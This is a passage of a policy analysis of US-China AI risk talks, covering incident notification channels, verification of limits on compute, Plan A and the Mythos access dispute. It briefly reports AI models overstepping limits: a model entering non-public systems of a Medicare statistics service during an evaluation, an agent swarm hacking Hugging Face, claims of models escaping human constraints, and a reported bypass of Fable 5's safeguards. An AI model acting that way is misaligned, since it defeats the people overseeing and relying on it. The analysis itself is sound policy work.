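The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses different terms. Its 2024 definition of an AI incident, which appears in the slides *Operationalizing AI Governance Before the Incident*, covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, even indirectly. The definition sets no minimum severity, so it would include a hiring program's wrongful rejection of one applicant. But it does require actual harm. The OECD calls a danger that has not yet hurt anyone a "hazard".

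The difference would matter if thieves copied a powerful model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. If the theft had not yet harmed anyone, the OECD would call it a hazard, but under the IAPS definition it could already be an incident. The IAPS approach suits a warning channel better, because a warning is most useful before harm occurs. Elmgren and Koh would still draw on the OECD's reporting framework for a standard notification form. The OECD wants consistent terms so that developers and officials can learn from incidents abroad, but China is not a member and might resist terms it had no part in writing.

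A case from June 2026 shows how hard it would be to apply the IAPS threshold. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a service that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes. The intrusion probably would not count as an incident under the threshold, because it did not call for a large-scale response. But if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, American officials would have had good reason to tell Beijing quickly, before it concluded that an American agency was responsible.

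In July, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, including many Chinese ones. This came closer to requiring an urgent response from both governments, but they could easily have disagreed about whether it did.

These cases suggest that the size of the response should not be the only test. A second test could be whether an AI system from one country had entered sensitive systems in the other, however little damage it did, since a small intrusion can look like an attack. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argued that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack because the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

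A single threshold would also force officials to choose between sending too many alerts and sending too few. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers for deciding when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. They draw on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Roughly, sharing means passing on general lessons and warnings, reporting means telling someone that a particular event has happened, and response means containing it. Elmgren and Koh say "notification" instead of "reporting" because "reporting" suggests a legal duty. With such distinctions, officials could discuss minor events at routine meetings and keep the urgent line for those that cannot wait.

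Some subjects belong in the wider dialogue but not on an emergency line. The Tsinghua center (CISS) suggests organizing the dialogue around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Misuse and malfunctions would produce most of the incidents. Systemic risks, such as widespread job losses, usually build up too slowly for anyone to send an alert.

### A hypothetical attack on several countries

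The following example is invented, but it uses the functions that IAPS proposes. The American participants are the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The Chinese participants are the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh suggest this pairing, among others.

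Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that maintains software for power companies and hospitals. Criminals hijack the agent, and it starts shutting down equipment in the United States, China and Germany. At 2 a.m. in Washington, the company's security team notices that hundreds of copies are issuing commands that no customer requested. Engineers shut down the copies on the company's own servers, but others are running on customers' machines.

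The company calls CAISI at 3 a.m. Technical staff there confirm that the agent is damaging equipment, that Chinese networks are among the targets and that the attack is spreading. The incident clearly meets the threshold, so at 3:40 the State Department's duty officer sends Beijing a first notice.

| Stage | What American officials send | What they withhold |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Time, type of system and sectors affected; network addresses and commands to look for; a statement that the cause is under investigation | The model's code and weights; the company's customer list; the flaw that the criminals used |
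| Updates every few hours | Corrections; instructions for disabling the agent; newly affected countries | Intelligence about suspects and how agencies are tracking them |
| Closing notice | Confirmation that the attack has stopped; any remaining dangers | Evidence for a prosecution |
| Review some weeks later | A timeline of who knew what and when; faults in the form or the procedure | Commercial secrets |

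Chinese technicians search for the addresses and commands, find them in two provincial power networks and disable the agent there. Beijing acknowledges the notice and adds that the agent has also reached a group of hospitals. The Americans did not know about the hospitals, and the information helps the company find more copies.

The hardest decision for the Americans is whether to describe the flaw. Chinese operators would be safer if they could repair it, but until the company has a fix, the details would also help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. Officials would probably first send instructions for disabling the agent, then describe the flaw once a repair was ready.

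In the review, the two sides would compare their timelines. They might find that the company had waited an hour before calling anyone, or that the form had no place to report copies running on customers' machines. They would then change the form and test it before the next emergency. They would leave questions of blame to prosecutors and to other diplomatic channels.

The channel might matter even more if Chinese technicians noticed the attack first. They would see computers at an American company's addresses shutting down parts of their power grid, which would look a lot like an attack by the American government. Beijing could use the channel to describe the commands and ask whether the Americans recognized them. CAISI would then call the company, which might not yet know that criminals had hijacked its agent. If the Chinese military used the Defense Telephone Link instead, the conversation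 might not start for two days.

### False alarms and distrust

Early notices will sometimes be wrong. If officials wait until they are sure, the notice may arrive too late to help, but if they pass on every suspicion, their counterparts may learn to ignore them or may disconnect networks for no reason.

According to AsiaOne, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline that a government could use to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. A civilian channel could use the same categories. Officials would find it easier to warn early if they could say they were still investigating. They should also be able to withdraw a mistaken notice without penalty.

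The recipient also has to decide whether to believe the sender, because a government that had launched an attack would have a strong reason to call it an accident. Relations over AI are already bad enough to make this a serious problem. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, and China called the accusation groundless.

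A simple reassurance would not be very convincing in these conditions. Technical details would be more convincing, because the recipient could check the addresses and commands against its own records and test the instructions for disabling the agent. Even then, the recipient would know only that the sender was helping to stop the attack and could not be certain who had started it.

Supporters of an incident channel disagree about whether it should address responsibility and intent. Elmgren and Koh want it limited to technical facts, with no attribution. Sun Chenghao hopes contact points and emergency procedures would help clarify intentions as well as facts, and Jiang's proposal would let a government deny that it had ordered an action. In the first hour of a crisis, that denial might matter more than the technical facts. As a compromise, each government could use the channel to make statements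 about its own agencies and systems, but not to accuse the other side.

### What officials may not know or may not admit

A government can pass on only what it knows. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, examines this problem through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The American and Russian centers exchange notices under arms control agreements over a permanently staffed line. Al-Sayed likes the short, formatted messages because preparing something similar for AI would force governments to settle technical and organizational questions. But those notices concern a government's own actions, while private companies develop and run frontier models.

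American developers share information with their government largely by choice. Al-Sayed points out that some recent intrusions by AI models became known only because the companies reported them, in some cases months later. She considers an AI version of the nuclear centres "pointless" unless governments also regulate the companies and hold them accountable. She also worries that focusing on contacts between governments will distract from the developers' responsibility for failures.

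Al-Sayed overstates this a little, because a channel would still help if Chinese technicians discovered an attack and asked Washington about it, even if the American company had reported nothing. But Al-Sayed is right about the situation in which a warning would be most valuable, when only the developer knows that something has gone wrong. China has reporting rules, but they do not show how quickly a report would reach the officials who answer the line.

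Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. They would start on the channel anyway, because AI risks are growing quickly and a channel will take time to build. This seems reasonable, since officials can improve domestic reporting while they build the channel. A commitment to warn Beijing might also give American officials a reason to demand faster reports from companies.

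Unequal reporting could cause political trouble, though. The intrusions into Hugging Face and the Australian service both involved an American developer, which may only mean that American companies disclose more. If Washington sent ten notices for every one it received, members of Congress would probably ask why it was telling China so much. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked private-sector involvement. He also doubted that a channel would do much to reduce competition.

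A channel would be least reliable when a government was itself responsible for the incident. If an intelligence agency lost control of an AI tool inside a foreign power grid, it could warn the other country only by revealing the operation. Elmgren and Koh would use other mechanisms for clearly hostile incidents that investigators have traced to a state. But officials often cannot tell in the first hours whether an incident fits that description, so they would have to start using the channel before knowing whether it was the right one.

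Such incidents could also be the most dangerous. Al-Sayed warns that AI agents might break into military networks linked to nuclear command systems. She notes that the 2022 U.S. Nuclear Posture Review suggested the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks. Jiang fears a faster sequence, in which one country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates.

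To prevent these situations, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. By mid-September, neither government had publicly endorsed her proposal or Jiang's military hotline. Without a military line for such cases, Washington or Beijing could still deny responsibility through the civilian channel, but the duty officer sending the denial might not know whether it was true.

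## Binding limits, or talks that sign nothing

An incident channel would help the two governments only after an AI system had done something dangerous. Some Americans want the talks to lead to limits on how quickly either country develops frontier models, to reduce such incidents. Others welcome the talks but think the United States should sign nothing, because it would keep its promises and China might not. Much of this disagreement depends on whether each country could check the other's compliance without learning secrets it could exploit.

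### Proposals for limits

Shortly before the September talks, three policy specialists at a left-leaning Washington think tank urged American officials to discuss the speed of AI development with their Chinese counterparts. Their report, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), concentrates on loss of control, the danger that people will no longer be able to direct or stop an advanced AI system. "Pacing" means slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety research has time to catch up. They did not expect a treaty from one meeting, but hoped for five results:

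- a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to slow down;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public;
- a statement by the two presidents about loss of control.

In September the governments promised only the first of these, in the form of the incident channel. None of the five would itself limit anything. The definition of a threat comes closest, because officials who agreed on one would then have to decide what to do when a model met it.

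The phrase "genuine security threat" came from the Chinese side. In a post before the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked Washington to distinguish such threats from technological competition. It also asked the Americans to show that any rules would bind their own companies, with public criteria and outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of the second request. Washington had restricted the release of several American models, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. That reading is generous, because CCTV had asked for public criteria and the federal framework for reviewing models was secret.

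The case for raising limits with Beijing relies on Chinese leaders' self-interest. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and Chinese leaders may worry more about an American laboratory releasing a model too quickly than about their own laboratories. If so, they have a reason to want limits on American developers. The think tank would open the discussion with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let Chinese officials ask questions.

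Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An optimist could read this as a sign that Washington would reconsider if Beijing were willing to pause. The Center for American Progress admits that it could also mean Washington would refuse regardless.

Some of the pressure for pacing comes from the AI industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading companies signed an open letter asking the U.S. government to support international efforts to pace "automated AI development", in which AI systems help build their successors, but they did not say how. Anthropic then called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow development when necessary. Neither company adopted a formal pause. Anthropic has been more competitive about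 China. In an essay on how the world might look in 2028, it credits export controls with holding Chinese laboratories back and attributes their progress to talent, loopholes in the controls and the copying of American models. A company can want both an American lead and a coordinated slowdown without contradiction, but Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that the slowdown was meant to preserve the lead.

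The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, around 2029 each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world stops training new models, though existing models can keep running. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but not to the weights.

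Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the inspections in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, which both sides' auditors could enter. The project estimates that these steps would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

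Plan A also prepares for the agreement to collapse. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, each country would move to seize the other's nearby data centres, and the owner would destroy the chips before its rival could take them.

The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests. It argues that China would agree because it shares the fear of losing control and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* replies that Washington would reject the deal for the same reason, since it would give Chinese firms American algorithms and time to catch up. But a deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Another critique, *AI 2040: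 Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions, which seems a serious gap in a regime that two rivals would run together.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now favours an approach that depends less on Beijing. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published in August, he said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. His approach is closer to Sheehan's idea of acting in parallel than to a treaty, although Sheehan did not propose a slowdown.

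### Pressure first, or red lines

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, also foresees limits, but only after the United States has moved further ahead. He worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department before he led U.S.-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. In May 2026 he estimated the American lead at eight months and thought much tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms that year.

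McGuire argues that if Beijing saw the gap growing and regarded American models as a threat, it would probably welcome a negotiation that placed "even modest constraints" on American AI. It would also be more likely to comply with an agreement, for fear that superior American models would detect cheating.

McGuire wants only talks for the present, because he thinks any agreement reached now would be impossible to verify and China would probably break it. MacCarthy and Schonander are therefore not quite right to present these mutual constraints as his goal for the current dialogue.

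Beijing may not respond to pressure in this way. Kimmel points out that China, which has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, seems to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind, and he considers this the best parallel to AI. McGuire himself notes that Chinese military strategists think arms control contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. People outside the military hold this view too. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a meeting in Beijing at which an American mentioned U.S.-Soviet nuclear coordination and a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

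McGuire's plan could also weaken Washington's interest in a deal. A lead large enough to frighten Beijing would give American officials less reason to accept limits on their own companies.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, takes a middle position. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he does not expect arms control but thinks the governments could "define red lines" on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models and their use by non-state actors. Most of these red lines would restrict uses of AI without limiting how capable each country's models could become, so neither country would have to give up a lead. MacCarthy and Schonander would still leave red lines for later.

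### The case against signing

The free-market R Street Institute's May 2026 paper *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", supports continuous communication, voluntary norms and channels for managing a crisis. R Street fears that useful talks will gradually turn into binding limits, especially if finance officials want commitments to announce at a summit, and that those limits would put a country that honoured them at a disadvantage to one that did not.

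R Street cites two arms control treaties that failed. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, after the other powers had spent years designing their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks AI would be at least as hard to control. Inspectors have no measure like tonnage, since a model's size is a poor guide to its abilities, and a research programme that broke the rules would look much like one that followed them.

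The biological example is the stronger of the two. Japan left the naval system openly, but its rivals had planned for limits that expired. The Soviet Union secretly cheated on the biological weapons convention, which had no inspection system that might have exposed it. This is a good argument against an unverified promise, but it does not show that a verified one would fail.

Even if the United States detects cheating, it may not respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Compartmentalizing AI could make this worse, because the harder officials work to shield the talks from other disputes, the more tempted they may be to overlook a violation that could end them.

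Other sceptics distrust even talks without commitments. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and expected a dialogue to involve the theft of intellectual property. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, so the disagreement was not strictly partisan.

China hawks also argue that Beijing can gain from negotiations without breaking any promises. As Kimmel summarizes their case, long talks delay changes to the status quo, which China prefers in some areas, and let Beijing look responsible while it avoids binding rules. The two sides may also use the same words differently. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. Kimmel thinks these are fair points but not a reason to give up on cooperation that would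 help both countries.

Delay hurts the United States only if it holds back during the talks. So far it has not held back on chips, as its November restrictions showed. The risk would be greater in a negotiation over binding limits, because Beijing could ask for a freeze on new export controls until the talks ended. But if McGuire is right that tighter controls would widen the American lead, delay would help Washington as long as it refused the freeze.

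### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

Critics of Beijing's record also cite its earlier promises on cybersecurity, the best known of which resembles the red lines Triolo has in mind. In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* adds that they promised to answer requests for help with cybercrime investigations and to set up two high-level working groups and a hotline. Washington had threatened sanctions beforehand, and the threat seemed to have worked. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so each side could still hack the other's government and military.

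Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable", since neither country trusted the other to judge whether a theft had a commercial purpose. But the evidence from the first year is fairly encouraging. FireEye, an American security company, studied 182 intrusions into U.S. targets by 72 Chinese groups. According to Lawfare, it found a steady decline before the agreement, then a rapid fall in the theft of American intellectual property to almost nothing. The Christian Science Monitor reported that FireEye counted 60 intrusions in February 2013 and only a handful by mid-2016, but also quoted a sceptic who thought the sample too small to show a trend.

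The pledge cannot explain the whole decline. FireEye's report *Red Line Drawn* dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It also identifies 13 suspected China-based groups that broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016.

The pledge may have allowed some of those intrusions. Carrier Management (2016) described two American companies where Chinese hackers had installed "back doors" for later use, although FireEye saw no sign that they had taken data. Both companies had government contracts, so the hackers may have been after military or official information, which the pledge did not protect. An investigator who found a back door might still not know whether China had broken the pledge, because hackers could use the same back door to steal either commercial or government information.

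Chinese hackers also seemed to have adapted. A senior U.S. Justice Department official confirmed that attacks had become fewer but more focused, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (2016). The Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in early 2016. Scott Harold of RAND told The Cipher Brief's *Trust but Verify* that many observers suspected a "probably temporary" change of tactics.

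Within three years, the 2015 commitment had lost its separate track and the dispute had moved into trade policy. In March 2018 the U.S. Trade Representative concluded that China was conducting and supporting unauthorized intrusions into American companies. Even then, Inside Cybersecurity quoted a reader of the findings who thought it "not clear" that China had violated the commitment, and the State Department cited no specific violation. American officials went further in December, when they charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against companies and said it broke the commitment. Morrison notes in *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, a memo for Congress, that cyber theft had become one of four issues in the trade investigation and part of the U.S.-China negotiations.

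Most likely, commercial theft fell for a time, partly because of the pledge and the threat of sanctions, but the improvement did not last. This supports the view that China's promises on technology need checking. It is weaker evidence that agreements handicap the side that obeys them, because the United States gave up very little. The *Statement for the Record* (2015) to a House committee records that Obama, when he announced the deal, said his government already did not steal secrets for commercial gain. Washington's main concession was not imposing sanctions. A limit on training AI models would require a much larger sacrifice from whichever country kept it.

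Compliance was also easier to check in 2015 than it would be for AI training. American security companies could look for intruders in their customers' networks, so nobody had to inspect anything in China. Secretly training a powerful model leaves no such traces in those networks.

### Why good monitoring can prevent an agreement

Arms races often leave countries no safer and much poorer, so rivals would gain from agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying. A team that checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

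In their model, one country could arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. An agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to make it a bad bet, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Under the security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much that the country doing it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. In slightly simplified notation, the transparency requirement is:

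δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitors detect a secret effort in a given period, and λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period. S is the value the agreement creates, which the cheater stands to lose. G is how much better off the cheater would be if it succeeded than if it were punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future slightly. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

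As an invented example that ignores the discount, suppose that S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and a secret effort has a 20 percent chance of success. Monitors then need to detect cheating at least 63 percent of the time. If the chance of success rises to 25 percent and nothing else changes, they need to detect it about 87 percent of the time. A fairly small increase in how quickly a country could cheat therefore requires much better monitoring.

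The security requirement limits that monitoring. If inspectors could reach 63 percent only by touring sites that also held important military secrets, the inspected country would refuse, and there would be no agreement even if both sides intended to comply.

Coe and Vaynman use the model to show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always reach an agreement without trusting each other, however strong the temptation to cheat. China's untrustworthiness alone therefore doesn't rule out an agreement. But a shared fear of disaster is not enough to secure one if the only adequate inspections would expose too much.

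Their historical cases fit this account well. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, and the great powers managed to limit only large warships, which their spies could count without inspections. On Coe and Vaynman's account, the powers could agree on the naval treaty because warships were easy to verify, whereas R Street treats the treaty as a warning about weapons that are hard to verify.

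### Monitoring AI development

AI falls between warships and biological weapons in how easily limits can be verified. Developers of frontier models need huge numbers of chips, which is why the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. The data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images can provide an independent check on their construction. A limit on building data centres might therefore need few inspections. A limit on training would need more, because satellite images cannot show what the chips inside are doing.

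*Proving the Negative* (Mark Daley, 2026) examines an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any very large training run in advance. To confirm that a data centre had not exceeded the threshold, monitors might want to know how many chips it had, how they were connected, how heavily it used them and what it was training. From this they could also learn how fast the country could mobilize its computing power and which sites did intelligence or military work. Even summary records might show the pace of a laboratory's experiments once analysts, with help from AI, combined them with satellite images and hiring data.

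Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, expects these problems to make one another worse. A government that fears spying will restrict what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which will increase the fear of spying. Better technology does not necessarily help, because a more powerful monitoring system may also be better at spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same point about emerging technologies generally, and argues that much depends on whether a country can demonstrate control over the information that monitors collect.

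Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that it reports only whether the inspected country has complied and lets that country confirm what information left the building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment for this kind of monitoring that operators could add to existing AI hardware. Confidential data would never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form, and the other country would receive only information that both had agreed to share. Guards and inspectors would still have to check that the devices were installed correctly, so some outsiders would need to enter the building. Daley considers it a conjecture that such a system would hold up against a determined government.

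Plan A would instead remove many of the secrets by requiring companies to publish their algorithms, so a Chinese auditor in an American data centre would have less to steal. Military and intelligence work would remain sensitive, though, and, as Friedman objects, the United States would give up much of its lead.

Any limit based on computing power would also become less useful over time. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and they can improve some models by letting them reason for longer after training. Astral Codex Ten accepts that no agreement based on such a limit could work once someone could train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's computers. In Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating would become both more likely to succeed and harder to detect.

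Declaring training runs would restrict each country less than capping them. Each could still develop whatever it wanted and would give up only the ability to surprise the other. That answers part of R Street's objection, since the country that complied would not have to slow down. But Daley points out that a government confident it could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one would see no reason to give warning.

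### Evidence that could change minds

A joint trial could test many of these claims. Engineers from both countries would monitor a working data centre while one team tried to hide a large training run and another tried to extract secrets from the monitoring data. If the monitors reliably caught hidden runs and the second team learned little, R Street's claim that nobody can tell compliance from cheating would be much weaker. Timing would matter too, because discovering a run after the developer had finished and copied the model would prevent nothing.

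Supporters of limits on computing power should also reconsider them if a developer could divide a large run among several companies without detection, or if small runs began to produce dangerous models. In either case the limits would give false reassurance, and Washington would do better to concentrate on the incident channel and the exchange of safety methods. The declaration on safety research that the Center for American Progress wants would still be possible, and the Center thinks the United States might benefit from honouring it even if China did not.

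Such trials need rules that stop either side from hiding bad results. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends giving a red team authority over the test plan and having it publish its negative findings as well. Nuclear scientists spent two decades on joint testing before governments used their work in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or separate national ones.

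Even with test results, governments would have to decide how much risk to accept. In early 1963, Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a nuclear test ban and Moscow offered three, and neither number was a scientific finding. American and Chinese officials could agree that a system caught nine out of ten hidden runs and still disagree about whether that was good enough.

A trial also wouldn't do much to settle the argument with McGuire, which is about how Beijing reacts to pressure. Better evidence would be whether Chinese officials become more willing to discuss limits as export controls tighten. If they respond mainly by building more chips of their own, his strategy will look much less promising. Some American officials want to stay ahead of China whatever it promises and would probably oppose a limit on American models even if the monitoring were perfect.

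## The case that chips and model access cannot be left out

American proposals for a technical exchange or an incident channel usually keep chips off the agenda. Many Chinese officials and scholars doubt that this can work. They argue that American limits on China's AI industry affect both what China can do about AI risks and how much it can trust what Americans say about safety. Some Americans also connect the two subjects, but they argue that a large American lead makes Beijing more willing to talk.

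### Development, security and containment

Chinese official language tends to pair AI development with *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. When the foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May, Guo Jiakun said the two countries should promote the "development and governance" of AI together, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In September he wanted the wider relationship to rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported. A dialogue that covered only risks would leave out development, which the ministry also wants to discuss.

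In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published on 16 November in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan (2026) argues that export controls harm safety work. The essay complains that "certain countries", clearly meaning mainly the United States, have repeatedly issued controls, split the AI supply chain and formed exclusive clubs. In Qing Yuan's account, trust between the major powers has kept falling as a result, and they have struggled to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Joint risk assessment is close to the work that MacCarthy and Schonander hope to protect by leaving chips out.

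Qing Yuan also treats unequal development as a danger in itself, citing World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models and attract 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. The argument is stronger for poor countries than for China, whose best models are close to the American ones.

In the same essay, Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals that threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, but cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. A Chinese author who complains about export controls can still take the risks of AI seriously.

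Other Chinese scholars say more directly that Washington uses security to hold China back. The head of the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, told People's Daily Online (2026) that some Americans stretch national security to justify containing China. In the same article, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that this abuse of security had badly damaged trust and made it harder for countries to cooperate on assessing risks.

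If both countries agreed to test their models for longer before release, each would have to use computing power for the tests, and export controls leave China with less to spare. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether Washington wanted safer models or just wanted to slow China's AI development. According to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts find it hard to trust American safety proposals while Washington calls China a strategic rival and keeps tightening its controls. Geopolitechs is written by someone who has taken part in Track 2 talks.

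These scholars mostly explain why cooperation is difficult. None of them says that China should refuse to discuss AI risks until it can buy the chips it wants, and Beijing has not done so either. Chinese officials objected to the controls at Geneva in 2024, but Beijing agreed to new talks in May 2026 and to a standing dialogue in September while the main controls were still in force.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

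In April 2026 access to American models became a second grievance. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to secure the world's most important software. It said the abilities of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had prompted the project. Mythos could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and offered it to selected organizations for defensive work. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

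Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organizations to join. That would bring the total to about 200, somewhat more than MacCarthy and Schonander's figure, and would still include no Chinese institution.

The Chinese think tank that Anthropic turned down had made its request that spring, when its representative pressed company officials at a closed Track 2 meeting that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in Singapore. TelecomLive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, a summary of a New York Times report, adds that the request alarmed the White House National Security Council. American officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved it. If so, the Chinese government wanted Mythos enough to ask for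 it through an unofficial meeting, though the think tank might have asked on its own initiative.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

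Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. There are two accounts of what prompted it. Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Unnamed sources in *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* described an earlier dispute over Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean firm that American officials suspected of ties to China. Both could be true, and the second suggests that the order was partly about China, although it also cut off every American ally.

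The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). But two weeks later MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users, so most foreigners apparently regained only the weaker model.

*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), published eight days before the June order, called Glasswing "an exclusive AI club" that preserved American leadership by shutting most countries out. Li Yan, who directs the president's office at China's CICIR, concluded that China needed advanced technology under its own control, because a blockade on models, computing power and technical standards would gravely threaten its security. The order probably strengthened this view in Beijing, since it showed that Washington could cut off foreign users of an American model overnight.

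### Whether assessing a risk requires access

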